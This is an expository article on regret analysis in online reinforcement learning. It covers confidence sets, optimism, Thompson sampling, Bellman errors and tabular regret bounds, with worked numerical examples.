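# Confidence-Set Shrinkage in Online Reinforcement Learning: Eluder Dimension, Bellman Rank and Bellman Eluder Dimension

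## Online reinforcement learning and the confidence-set method

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an algorithm can learn to act well by trial and error. In online reinforcement learning, the algorithm, usually called the learner, starts without a dataset. It acts in an unknown environment, observes the rewards, and uses them to choose better actions. The reward it gives up while learning counts as a loss. Theorists study how small this loss can be and which features of the environment determine it.

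One family of algorithms with provable guarantees uses confidence sets. The learner starts from a set of candidate descriptions of the environment, discards those that fit the data badly, and acts as if the most favourable remaining candidate were true. Its losses depend on how quickly the remaining candidates come to agree about the actions it takes. Much of the theory measures that speed with one of three quantities: the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013; the Bellman rank, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2017; and the Bellman eluder dimension, which Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi designed in 2021 to cover the other two.

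### Bandits: one decision per round

The simplest online problem is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of A actions, or arms, and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. The mean reward f⋆(a) depends only on the chosen arm a, and the learner does not know f⋆. A doctor choosing among A treatments for a stream of similar patients faces roughly this problem.

Write a⋆ for the arm with the highest mean and aₜ for the arm chosen in round t. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not playing a⋆ throughout:

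Reg(T) = Σₜ ( f⋆(a⋆) − f⋆(aₜ) ), summed over rounds t = 1, …, T.

The learner's average regret per round goes to zero if its total regret grows more slowly than T, for example like √T, but not if it grows in proportion to T.

The learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Supervised learning does not have this restriction. Its data come from a source that the learner does not influence, and fitting them as well as possible is already close to optimal. If a finite set F of candidate functions contains the true one, the expected squared error of the best fit after T examples is of order log|F|/T, regardless of the number of possible inputs.

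The same strategy can fail badly in a bandit. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an example with two arms. Arm 1 always gives reward 1/2, and arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. A greedy learner tries each arm once and from then on plays whichever has the higher average. With probability 1/4, the single trial of arm 2 gives 0, so the learner settles on arm 1 and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. It then loses about 250 units of reward over 1,000 rounds. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to partial feedback rather than to data arriving one at a time, since a greedy learner that saw both rewards in every round would do fine. Under partial feedback, even the best learner has worst-case regret of order √(AT), because without further structure it has to try every arm.

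### Markov decision processes: many decisions per episode

Most reinforcement learning problems involve a sequence of decisions in which early choices affect later options. The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP). Each episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. At step h the learner observes a state sₕ, takes an action aₕ and receives a reward rₕ. The next state sₕ₊₁ is random, with probabilities that depend only on h, sₕ and aₕ. Every episode starts from the same state s₁, and the rewards in an episode add up to at most 1. A bandit is an MDP with a single state and H = 1.

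A policy π assigns an action to every state and step. Its value function Vₕ^π(s) is the expected reward from step h to the end of the episode when the learner is in state s and follows π. Its Q-function Qₕ^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the learner first takes action a and then follows π. At least one policy is optimal from every state, and Q⋆ denotes its Q-function. A learner that knows Q⋆ can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest Q⋆ value in each state. For any function f of states and actions, the greedy policy π_f picks the action with the largest f value in each state.

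The Bellman operator connects one step to the next. Applied to a function g that predicts future reward from step h+1 onwards, it returns the prediction for step h that g implies:

The Bellman operator Bₕ maps a function g to the function Bₕ g, whose value at (s, a) is the expected value of rₕ + max over a′ of g(sₕ₊₁, a′), given that sₕ = s and aₕ = a.

The optimal Q-function satisfies Q⋆ₕ = Bₕ Q⋆ₕ₊₁ at every step h, with Q⋆ set to zero after the last step. The Bellman error of a function f at step h is fₕ − Bₕ fₕ₊₁, which is generally nonzero when f is not Q⋆.

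The expected Bellman errors of f along its own greedy policy add up to the amount by which f overestimates that policy's value. For example, suppose that in a two-step episode without randomness, f predicts a total of 0.7 for its preferred first action. The action pays 0.1 and leads to a state where f predicts 0.4 for the best continuation, so the first Bellman error is 0.7 − (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. The continuation pays 0.25, so the second error is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. The episode earns 0.35, which is 0.35 less than f predicted, and the two errors also sum to 0.35.

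Regret in an MDP is the sum over T episodes of V⋆₁(s₁) − V₁^π(s₁), where V⋆₁(s₁) is the optimal value and π is the policy played in that episode. Exploration is also harder than in a bandit. In the combination lock, a standard example, one of two actions at each step continues the episode and the other ends it with no reward. The learner is rewarded only after H correct choices in a row. A learner that picks actions at random finds the reward with probability 2⁻ᴴ per episode, so for H = 20 it needs about a million episodes on average. Occasional random exploration is somewhat wasteful in a bandit, but here it is impractical when H is large.

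### From regret to sample complexity

In some applications, the quality of the final policy matters more than the reward lost during training. The relevant measure is then sample complexity, which is the number of episodes the learner needs to output, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of the best.

A regret bound implies a sample-complexity bound. If regret after T episodes is at most c√T, the learner can output one of the T policies it played, chosen uniformly at random. That policy's expected shortfall from the optimal policy is the average regret, which is at most c/√T and falls to ε once T reaches c²/ε². With c = 10 and ε = 0.1, that takes 10,000 episodes. The shortfall exceeds twice the average with probability at most 1/2, and the learner can reduce this risk by repeating the whole procedure a few times and testing the resulting policies against each other. Jin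 and colleagues use this argument to turn regret of order H√(dT) into a sample complexity of order H²d/ε², where d is their measure of difficulty and both expressions leave out a factor for the size of the function class.

The reverse conversion, from a sample-complexity bound to a regret bound, gives a weaker rate. A learner that uses c²/ε² episodes to find an ε-optimal policy and then commits to it has regret of up to c²/ε² + εT over T episodes. With the best choice of ε, this is of order T^(2/3) rather than √T.

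### Function classes

In a large problem the learner cannot try every action in every state, so it generalises from what it has tried using a function class F, the set of candidate functions it starts with. In a bandit these are candidate reward functions. In an MDP they are usually candidate Q-functions, with one part Fₕ of the class for each step h, although some algorithms instead use a model class whose members describe the transitions and rewards. If the action a is a drug dose, for example, F might contain every line f(a) = θa with θ between 0 and 1, so a trial of one dose gives information about all the others.

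Almost every result in the area assumes realisability, meaning that the true function (f⋆ in a bandit, Q⋆ in an MDP) belongs to F. The straight lines satisfy this if the drug's effect is proportional to the dose, but not if the effect peaks and then declines.

Many results for MDPs also need completeness, which means that the Bellman operator Bₕ maps every function in Fₕ₊₁ to a function in Fₕ. The set of all functions on a finite state space is complete. So is the class that contains only Q⋆, since the Bellman operator maps Q⋆ to itself. But adding a single wrong function g to that class can break completeness, because Bₕ g may not be in the class. Enlarging a class therefore never harms realisability but may destroy completeness, which makes completeness the more awkward assumption. Jin and colleagues use a looser form that gives the learner a second class G and requires only that G contain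 Bₕ f for every f in F. *Eluder dimension* (2026) relies on realisability and this generalised completeness to extend Jin and colleagues' algorithm to other loss functions.

The covering number N(F, ε) measures the size of an infinite class F. It is the smallest number of functions such that every member of F lies within ε of one of them at every input. For the constant functions with values in [0, 1] and ε = 0.1, it is 5, since the constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are enough. Bounds usually involve only the logarithm of the covering number, which for linear functions with d parameters is roughly proportional to d.

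Realisability and a small log-size are enough for supervised learning but not for reinforcement learning. Foster and Rakhlin present a result of Krishnamurthy and colleagues showing that, for any number of states S, there is a class of S candidate MDPs with two actions each, and so a log-size of just log S, on which every algorithm has regret of order at least √(min(S, 2ᴴ)·T), capped at the trivial maximum of T. Some further property of the problem must explain why learning is sometimes feasible, and the dimensions named at the start are attempts to identify it.

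### The confidence-set loop

The method itself is a short loop. In round t, or episode t in an MDP, the learner does the following.

1. It finds the function in F that best fits the data so far, usually the one with the smallest total squared error.
2. It keeps every function whose total squared error exceeds the smallest by at most β. These functions form the confidence set Cₜ, and β is its radius.
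3. It picks the most optimistic member of Cₜ, the one that predicts the highest reward for its own best action or greedy policy.
4. It plays that action or policy.
5. It adds the observed rewards (and, in an MDP, the observed states) to the data and returns to the first step.

The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) calls the principle behind the third step optimism in the face of uncertainty, and notes that it applies to many sequential decision problems besides bandits. In an MDP, the squared error compares fₕ(sₕ, aₕ) with rₕ plus the highest value that f itself predicts at the next state. GOLF, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, runs this loop with that squared error.

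The radius β has to be large enough that the true function stays in Cₜ with high probability, so in practice it grows with the logarithm of the class size. The set shrinks as data arrive because the squared errors of wrong functions accumulate while β stays fixed. The key quantity is the width of Cₜ at an action, which is the largest difference between two members' predictions of that action's reward.

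### Three rounds with two arms

In this example, a bandit has two arms and four candidate reward functions, W, X, Y and Z. The true function is Y, under which arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.6 and arm 2 a mean of 0.4. Each reward is within 0.1 of its arm's mean, so Y's squared error grows by at most 0.01 per round, and a radius of β = 0.03 is certain to keep Y in the confidence set for three rounds. The table gives each candidate's predictions and its total squared error after each round.

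| Candidate | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Error after round 1 | Error after round 2 | Error after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.285 |
| X | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.069 |
| Y (true) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Cut-off (smallest error + β) | | | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.035 |

In round 1 there are no data, so all four candidates are in the set. The most optimistic is W, which predicts 0.9 for arm 2. The learner plays arm 2, receives 0.37 and incurs a regret of 0.2. The error of W rises to 0.281, far above the cut-off, so the learner removes W from the set.

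*Round 2.* X has the highest remaining prediction, 0.8 for arm 1. The learner plays arm 1 and receives 0.58. X's prediction was too high by about 0.2, so the learner eliminates X. This time the mistake caused no regret, because arm 1 is the best arm.

In round 3, Y and Z remain, and both predict that arm 1 is best, with a reward of 0.6. The learner plays it and receives 0.66, and both candidates stay in the set.

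The learner never finds out whether Y or Z is true. Y and Z disagree about arm 2, but both rank it below arm 1, so the difference does not affect what the learner should do. This is why the theory tracks the confidence set's width at the actions the learner takes, rather than its overall size.

The first two rounds also show why optimism is a sensible way to explore. As long as the true function is in the set, the most optimistic prediction is at least as high as the best true mean. If the chosen arm does as well as predicted, the learner has lost nothing. If it falls short, the reward is evidence against the function that gave the prediction. A pessimistic or greedy learner has no such protection, since it gets no data from an arm that it wrongly believes to be bad.

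When rewards are noisier, one reward below a candidate's prediction is weak evidence against it, so a wrong candidate survives longer. If the candidate overestimates an arm's mean reward by Δ, each play of that arm adds, on average, Δ² more to the candidate's squared error than to the true function's, so the learner may need about β/Δ² plays to discard it. For β = 3 and Δ = 0.2, that is 75 plays.

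### How often can optimism fail?

Bounding regret therefore reduces to counting how many times the optimistic function can overestimate the arm it selects. Without noise, this count has two crude bounds. Each overestimate is contradicted by the observed reward, so a finite class F allows at most |F| − 1 of them. There can also be at most one per arm, because after one noiseless play all the remaining functions agree about that arm. Neither bound helps when both the class and the set of actions are infinite, as in the straight-line dose model, even though a single noiseless trial at any non-zero dose identifies the true function in that model. A useful count has to reflect how much the reward of one action reveals about the rewards of others, and the eluder dimension is the first of the three measures to do so. All three measures address how many times optimism can be wrong by more than ε,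 for a given class and tolerance ε.

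## How a confidence set is built and how its width bounds regret

When rewards are noisy, the confidence-set loop needs a rule for how much misfit to tolerate. Russo and Van Roy gave a rule that works for any class of bounded reward functions in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (2013). Let f̂ₜ be the least-squares fit to the rounds before t. Measure the distance between two functions f and g by their disagreement at the decisions the learner has taken:

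Dₜ(f, g) = Σ ( f(aₛ) − g(aₛ) )², summed over rounds s before t.

The confidence set Cₜ contains every f in F with Dₜ(f, f̂ₜ) ≤ β. Two functions can be at distance zero under Dₜ even if they differ greatly on untried actions.

### Why the true function stays in the set

The radius β has to allow for the possibility that a wrong function fits the data better than the true one by luck. Russo and Van Roy assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter η, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation η. Rewards between 0 and 1 always satisfy this with η = 1/2. Write Sₜ(f) for the total squared error of f before round t. Their first lemma is that, for any fixed function f, with probability at least 1 − δ and in all rounds at once,

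Sₜ(f) ≥ Sₜ(f⋆) + ½ Dₜ(f, f⋆) − 4η² log(1/δ).

A wrong function can therefore have a lower squared error than the true one only if the two are close on the data, with Dₜ(f, f⋆) below 8η² log(1/δ).

The proof compares a penalty with luck. Let gₛ = f(aₛ) − f⋆(aₛ) be the mistake that f makes in round s, and let εₛ be the noise in that round's reward. Round s then adds gₛ² − 2gₛεₛ more to the squared error of f than to that of f⋆. The gₛ² is a penalty that f always pays. The 2gₛεₛ is luck, which averages zero and is small wherever f is nearly right. To limit the total luck, take any λ > 0 and consider the quantity

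exp( λ Σ 2gₛεₛ − 2λ²η² Σ gₛ² ).

This process starts at 1, and under the sub-Gaussian assumption its expected value never rises from one round to the next. Ville's inequality (1939) states that a non-negative process of this kind ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total luck stays below log(1/δ)/λ + 2λη² Σ gₛ² in every round. With λ = 1/(4η²), this bound equals 4η² log(1/δ) plus half of the total penalty. The other half of the penalty remains, which proves the lemma. The argument holds even if the learner chooses aₛ based on earlier rewards, because gₛ is already fixed when the noise εₛ arrives.

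The lemma covers a function chosen before the data, whereas the learner picks f̂ₜ after seeing them. If F has N functions, the remedy is to apply the lemma to each of them with δ/N in place of δ. The chance that it fails for any of them is then at most δ, so it holds for f̂ₜ too, whichever function that turns out to be. This step is called a union bound. By definition, f̂ₜ has no more squared error than f⋆, so ½ Dₜ(f̂ₜ, f⋆) is at most 4η² log(N/δ). With

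β = 8η² log(N/δ),

f⋆ stays in the confidence set in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.

The loop in the previous section compared squared errors rather than distances, and the lemma also covers that version. The squared error of f⋆ never exceeds another function's by more than 4η² log(N/δ), so a slack of β/2 is enough to keep f⋆ in the set. Every f in the set then satisfies Dₜ(f, f⋆) ≤ 2β. Foster and Rakhlin show that the two versions coincide for a single arm with no structure when they use the same slack. After n plays with average reward r̄, predicting v instead of r̄ adds n(v − r̄)² to the squared error. With slack β, both sets are therefore the interval from r̄ − √(β/n) to r̄ + √(β/n), the usual confidence interval for a mean.

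### A fixed radius and a falling width

Suppose F has 1,000 functions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we allow a 5% chance that the confidence set ever excludes the true function. Then β = 8 × ¼ × log(1,000/0.05), which is about 19.8.

If the learner has played action a n times, those rounds alone contribute n(f(a) − f̂ₜ(a))² to the distance between f and the fit. Every member of the set therefore predicts a reward within √(β/n) of the fit's prediction, and the width at a is at most 2√(β/n). This bound is 0.89 after 100 plays and 0.089 after 10,000. For the first 79 plays it is above 1, so it is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

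The radius β stays at 19.8, so all of the narrowing comes from growth in n. Enlarging the class from 1,000 functions to a million raises β to 33.6 and the bound on the width by only about 30%. The calculation counts only plays of a, although in a class such as the dose model, plays of other actions also narrow the width at a.

An infinite class needs one more step, because a union bound over infinitely many functions gives an infinite radius. Russo and Van Roy apply the lemma only to a finite cover of F at scale α, whose size is the covering number N(F, α). Moving from a function to its nearest neighbour in the cover changes the squared error by an amount roughly proportional to α in each round, so the radius needs an extra term that grows with αt:

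βₜ = 8η² log( N(F, α)/δ ) + 2αt ( 8 + √(8η² log(4t²/δ)) ).

The square root allows for occasional large noise, and the overall failure probability rises to 2δ. A finer cover increases the first term and reduces the second. If the learner knows the number of rounds T in advance, setting α = 1/T² makes the second term negligible when T is large.

In the dose model, with doses between 0 and 1, a cover at scale α needs about 1/(2α) lines. With η = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, a run of 100 rounds needs 5,000 lines and a radius of about 23.3. A run of 10,000 rounds needs 50 million lines, but the radius grows only to 41.4. If the learner always gives the full dose, the bound on the final width is 0.97 after 100 rounds and 0.13 after 10,000. For linear functions with d parameters, the radius is of order d log(T/δ).

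### Other losses, including log-likelihood

Nothing in the method requires squared error. For any loss ℓ that scores a prediction against an observed reward, the learner can keep every f in F with

Σ ℓ(rₛ, f(aₛ)) ≤ (smallest total loss in F) + βₜ.

When each candidate f specifies a probability distribution over outcomes, a natural loss is the negative log-likelihood, −log p_f(y), where p_f(y) is the probability that f assigns to the observed outcome y. This loss is useful for MDPs because a candidate model may predict the next state, which is often not a number, so squared error does not apply.

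The proof that the true function stays in the set is even shorter here. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) fixes a candidate f and tracks the probability f assigns to all the outcomes so far, divided by the probability under the true function. A new outcome y multiplies this ratio by p_f(y)/p_⋆(y). The average of that factor under the true distribution is Σ p_⋆(y) · p_f(y)/p_⋆(y) = Σ p_f(y), which is 1. The expected ratio therefore stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A union bound over N candidates gives a radius of log(N/δ), which has no noise parameter and equals 9.9 in the example with 1,000 functions.

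The choice of loss makes a large difference for rare events. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.05 and a candidate predicts 0.001. Under squared error, the candidate's expected excess loss is 0.049² = 0.0024 per play, so it takes about 4,100 plays to reach a slack of 9.9 (β/2 in the earlier example). Under log-likelihood, each success adds log(0.05/0.001) = 3.9 to the candidate's excess loss. The expected excess is 0.148 per play, which reaches the same slack in about 67 plays.

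*Eluder dimension* has a corresponding general result. Its algorithm minimises costs, so optimism means choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost over the confidence set. The result allows any loss that meets three conditions. The excess loss of f over the true function must be bounded, its variance must be at most a constant multiple of its mean, and its mean must be at least a constant multiple of (f(a) − f⋆(a))²/(f(a) + f⋆(a)). The second condition keeps random fluctuations in the excess loss small when f is nearly right. Log loss and Poisson loss, a similar loss often used for counts, satisfy all three. Squared loss fails the third, and it cannot give regret bounds that improve when the best action has a cost close to zero.

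*Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) describes an alternative to the union bound for handling a fit chosen after seeing the data. The method dates back at least to Robbins and Siegmund in 1970. The learner predicts each outcome before seeing it, and keeps every candidate whose total loss exceeds that of these predictions by at most log(1/δ). Better predictions give a smaller set.

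Kirschner and colleagues also prove a version that replaces the best fit with the average likelihood of all candidates under a prior distribution. With a uniform prior over N candidates, the average likelihood is at least 1/N of the highest, so this set is never larger than the union-bound set. It can be much smaller: if 100 of the 1,000 candidates tie for the best fit and the rest fit far worse, the slack above the best fit drops from 9.9 to 5.3.

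### Regret is at most the sum of widths

Let Uₜ(a) and Lₜ(a) be the highest and lowest predictions for action a among the members of Cₜ, so that the width is wₜ(a) = Uₜ(a) − Lₜ(a). The optimistic learner plays the action aₜ with the highest Uₜ. If f⋆ is in the set, then

f⋆(a⋆) ≤ Uₜ(a⋆) ≤ Uₜ(aₜ) and f⋆(aₜ) ≥ Lₜ(aₜ).

The first inequality holds because f⋆ is one of the functions over which Uₜ takes the maximum, and the second because the learner chose aₜ. Subtracting gives f⋆(a⋆) − f⋆(aₜ) ≤ wₜ(aₜ), and summing over the rounds gives

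Reg(T) ≤ Σₜ wₜ(aₜ).

If f⋆ is not in the set, the regret in each round is still at most 1, so this case adds at most T times the failure probability to the expected regret. Setting the failure probability to 1/T limits this addition to one unit of reward. With 1,000 functions and 10,000 rounds, β is then 32.2 instead of 19.8.

In the three-round example with candidates W, X, Y and Z, the widths at the chosen arms were 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which sum to 0.8, while the regret was 0.2. The bound is loose here because it also counts disagreement below the true mean, which adds no regret.

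The proof assumes only that F is realisable, so the bound holds for every realisable class, including those on which learning is hopeless. The classes differ in how large the sum of widths can become. The confidence set limits how much its functions disagree on past actions, while wₜ(aₜ) is how much they disagree on the next one. Foster and Rakhlin identify this mismatch as the remaining obstacle. If the next action has little in common with the earlier ones, its width can be close to 1 even after thousands of rounds.

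### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, introduced in 1933, explores without computing a confidence set. It starts from a prior distribution over F and updates it to a posterior as rewards arrive. In each round it draws one function from the posterior and plays the best action for that function. Its Bayesian regret is its expected regret when the true function is drawn from the prior. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) shows that the sum of widths bounds this regret too.

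The key observation is that, given the data so far, the sampled function and the true function have the same distribution. The played action aₜ and the best action a⋆ therefore also have the same distribution. Since the data determine Uₜ, the expected values of Uₜ(aₜ) and Uₜ(a⋆) are equal. Suppose, for example, that arm 1 is best with posterior probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.3, and that their upper bounds are 0.8 and 0.6. Thompson sampling plays arm 1 with probability 0.7, so both expectations are 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74. The learner can add one and subtract the other without changing the expected regret:

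E[ f⋆(a⋆) − f⋆(aₜ) ] = E[ f⋆(a⋆) − Uₜ(a⋆) ] + E[ Uₜ(aₜ) − f⋆(aₜ) ].

When f⋆ is in the set, the first term on the right is at most zero and the second is at most the width wₜ(aₜ). When f⋆ is outside the set, both terms can be positive. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) bounds their sum by 2 per round in that case, where the 2013 paper used 1. With a failure probability of 1/T, the difference is one unit of reward over the whole run.

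Thompson sampling's confidence sets appear only in its analysis, so its regret bound holds for every valid way of constructing them, including the best one. An optimistic algorithm must use a particular construction, and any slack in it can increase regret. Thompson sampling's guarantee, however, holds on average over the prior rather than for every function in F. If the learner uses the wrong prior, the bound grows by at most a factor equal to the largest ratio of the true prior's density to the assumed prior's density.

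Russo and Van Roy measured how much slack in the confidence radius adds to regret, using a simulation with 100 actions and rewards that were linear in 10 unknown parameters. Over 1,000 rounds, averaged across 5,000 runs, two optimistic algorithms with confidence sets from published theorems had regret of 339.7 and 198.7. Thompson sampling, given the correct prior, had regret of 97.5, and an optimistic algorithm with a radius tuned for low regret had 68.9. This suggests that the higher regret of the first two algorithms came from their theoretical radii rather than from optimism itself. But a real learner could not tune its radius this way, because the tuning used the outcomes of the same 1,000-round problem.

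For some goals, regret depends on the squares of the widths. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh study a learner that aims to choose each action a with probability proportional to exp(κ f⋆(a)), where a larger κ favours high rewards more strongly. Its regret is its shortfall on an objective that combines reward with a penalty for straying from a reference distribution. For an optimistic learner, this regret is at most κ/2 times the expected sum of squared widths, plus a failure term. In standard classes that sum grows only logarithmically with T. As κ grows, the target approaches always playing the best action and this bound becomes useless, so regret is bounded by the ordinary sum of widths instead.

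### The version for episodes

In an MDP, Bellman errors take the place of widths. As the example without randomness in the previous section illustrated, they add up to the amount by which a candidate Q-function f overestimates the value of its greedy policy π_f. With f set to zero after step H, the general identity is

max over a of f₁(s₁, a) − V₁^{π_f}(s₁) = Σₕ E[ fₕ(sₕ, aₕ) − (Bₕ fₕ₊₁)(sₕ, aₕ) ], summed over steps h = 1, …, H.

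The expectation is over the states and actions that π_f itself visits in the true environment.

The proof expands each term. By the definition of the Bellman operator, (Bₕ fₕ₊₁)(sₕ, aₕ) is the expected value of rₕ plus the largest fₕ₊₁ value at the next state. Since π_f is greedy, that largest value is fₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁), the value at the action it goes on to take. The term for step h is therefore

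E[ fₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ] − E[ rₕ ] − E[ fₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁) ].

In the sum over steps, the fₕ₊₁ subtracted in each term cancels with the fₕ₊₁ added in the next. The last term subtracts zero, so the sum equals the predicted value f₁(s₁, a₁) minus the expected rewards, which add up to the value of π_f.

The gap between predicted and achieved value depends only on Bellman errors in the states π_f visits, as a two-step example with random transitions shows. Suppose that f predicts 0.6 for its preferred first action, which gives no reward and leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. f predicts 0.8 in X and 0.2 in Y, but its greedy actions there earn 0.5 and 0.2. The first Bellman error is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The second is 0.3 in X and 0 in Y, or 0.15 on average. The sum is 0.25, which equals the predicted 0.6 minus the achieved 0.35. If a different first action leads to a state Z where f is badly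 wrong, that error does not appear in the sum, because π_f never reaches Z.

The learner plays the greedy policy of f, the member of its confidence set with the highest predicted value at s₁. If Q⋆ is in the set, this prediction is at least V⋆₁(s₁), so the regret in the episode is at most the sum of expected Bellman errors on the right-hand side. As Foster and Rakhlin note, the argument requires optimism only at the first step, so the bound holds even if f underestimates Q⋆ at later steps. The errors add up across steps, so if each is at most 0.01 in a 20-step episode, the regret is at most 0.2.

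A similar result holds when the candidates are models of the environment instead of Q-functions. If the rewards are known and add up to at most 1, a policy's value in a candidate model exceeds its true value by at most the sum over steps of the expected total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. The expectation is again over the states that the policy visits in the true environment, and total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. Likelihood-based sets are useful in MDPs because they limit how far the remaining models' predictions can be from the truth on the data.

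In MDPs, the mismatch between past and present decisions is again present, but it is between distributions over states and actions rather than between single actions. A confidence set for Q-functions, such as the one in GOLF, keeps Bellman errors small on average over the states earlier policies visited. The regret of the next episode depends on the errors in the states the new policy visits, some of which may never have appeared in the data.

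## How fast confidence sets shrink in tabular and linear problems

Regret is at most the sum of the confidence-set widths at the actions the learner plays. We can bound this sum directly in tabular and linear problems. In a tabular problem, the learner keeps separate statistics for each action, so each width depends only on how many times that action has been played. In a linear problem, rewards are linear in known features, and the confidence set is an ellipsoid whose volume measures how much the learner has learned.

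### Tabular bandits

In a bandit with A arms where F contains every function from the arms to [0, 1], playing one arm gives no information about the others. The learner can then keep one interval per arm, whose width after n plays of that arm is 2√(β/n). Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of bounded rewards strays from its mean, shows that with β = ½ log(2AT/δ), every arm's interval contains that arm's mean reward for all n up to T, with probability at least 1 − δ.

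Suppose the learner plays arm a Nₐ times in total. The first play costs at most 1. At the later plays the widths are 2√β times 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, and comparison with an integral gives 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N. The counts Nₐ add up to T, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they are all equal to T/A, which makes it √(AT). Over all arms and rounds, therefore,

Σ 1/√n ≤ 2√(AT) and Reg(T) ≤ A + 4√(βAT).

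Foster and Rakhlin describe this as a quantitative form of the pigeonhole principle. An arm's interval can be wide only if the arm has few plays, and each play narrows it. For A = 10 and T = 10,000, the sum of 1/√n is at most 632. With δ = 0.05, the radius is 7.6 and the regret bound is about 3,500, or 0.35 per round. After a million rounds, the bound is about 40,000, or 0.04 per round.

The worst case occurs only when some arms are almost as good as the best one. If an arm's mean is Δ below the best, the optimistic learner plays it only while its confidence interval is at least Δ wide, so it plays that arm at most 4β/Δ² + 1 times. With nine arms that are each 0.2 worse than the best, regret over the same 10,000 rounds is at most about 1,370.

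T still enters that bound through β. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, remove it by letting each interval depend only on the number of times its arm has been pulled. With probability 1 − δ, the regret then stays below a constant however long the learner runs. This is compatible with Lai and Robbins's 1985 proof that expected regret must grow at least like log T, because regret can grow in proportion to T in the remaining fraction δ of runs. Setting δ = 1/T limits how much those runs add to expected regret, but makes the bound grow like log T again.

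### Counting visits in a Markov decision process

In a tabular MDP with S states, the learner counts nₕ(s, a), the number of times it has taken action a in state s at step h. UCB-VI, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses these counts to build optimistic Q-functions. Before each episode it estimates next-state probabilities from their observed frequencies. It then works backwards from the last step, setting the value of (s, a) to the known reward, plus the estimated average of the optimistic values at the next state, plus a bonus of order 1/√nₕ(s, a). It caps each value at 1 and plays the greedy policy.

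The bonus has to cover the error in the estimated average of V⋆ₕ₊₁. Then, if the values at step h+1 are optimistic, so are the values at step h, and by induction so are those at every earlier step. The regret of the episode is at most the sum of the Bellman errors along the path of the played policy, and each error is of order 1/√n after n visits to that step, state and action. The pigeonhole sum now runs over HSA combinations of step, state and action, with HT visits in total, so it is at most 2H√(SAT).

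The Bellman error involves the optimistic values at the next step, which depend on the same data as the estimated frequencies. The simplest proof therefore bounds the error for every possible function of the next state. Checking the functions that take only the values 0 and 1 is enough, but there are 2^S of them, and a union bound over them multiplies the squared error by about S. This adds a factor of √S to the regret, which is then of order HS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. A more careful proof uses the fact that the optimistic values approach V⋆ as data accumulate. This moves the extra √S into a term that hardly grows with T, and the main term becomes H√(SAT).

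A last improvement comes from variance. A visit to a pair whose next-step value has variance v leaves an error of about √(v/n), which is small wherever the next state hardly matters. Along an episode, these variances add up on average to no more than the variance of the total reward, which is at most 1/4 because the total lies between 0 and 1. Write c for a combination of step, state and action. Its errors add up to about 2√(N_c v_c), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum over all HSA combinations by

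2√( HSA · Σ N_c v_c ) ≤ 2√( HSA · T/4 ) = √(HSAT).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the three bounds are 6.3 million, 632,000 and 141,000 for S = 100, A = 10, H = 20 and a million episodes. The first is useless because regret cannot exceed a million.

### The best possible tabular regret

Domingues and colleagues proved in 2021 that no algorithm can improve on the order √(HSAT) in the worst case. Most papers write this rate as √(H³SAT) because they let each reward be as large as 1, so the total reward in an episode can reach H.

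UCB-VI reaches that rate with variance-based bonuses, but only once T exceeds about S³AH³, because until then a term in its regret bound that does not grow with T dominates. Later algorithms shortened this burn-in. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) eliminated it by modifying MVP, an earlier optimistic algorithm. Up to logarithmic factors, their regret bound is the smaller of √(H³SAT) and the trivial bound HT for every T. The table gives the burn-in when S = 100, A = 10 and H = 20.

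| Algorithm | Logarithmic factor under the square root | Episodes before the rate holds |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-VI (2017) | log² T | S³AH³, or 80 billion |
| UCBMQ (2021) | log³ T | SAH⁵, or 3.2 billion |
| MVP (2021) | log² T | S³AH, or 200 million |
| Modified MVP (2023) | log⁵ T | none |
| MORE-UCBVI (2026) | none | sufficiently large T |

"None" in the row for modified MVP leaves out logarithmic factors. At a million episodes with δ = 0.05, the log⁵(SAHT/δ) under the square root multiplies the bound by about 3,700, so the guarantee is still vacuous. The result establishes how regret scales with S, A, H and T but does not give a useful numerical bound for a problem of this size.

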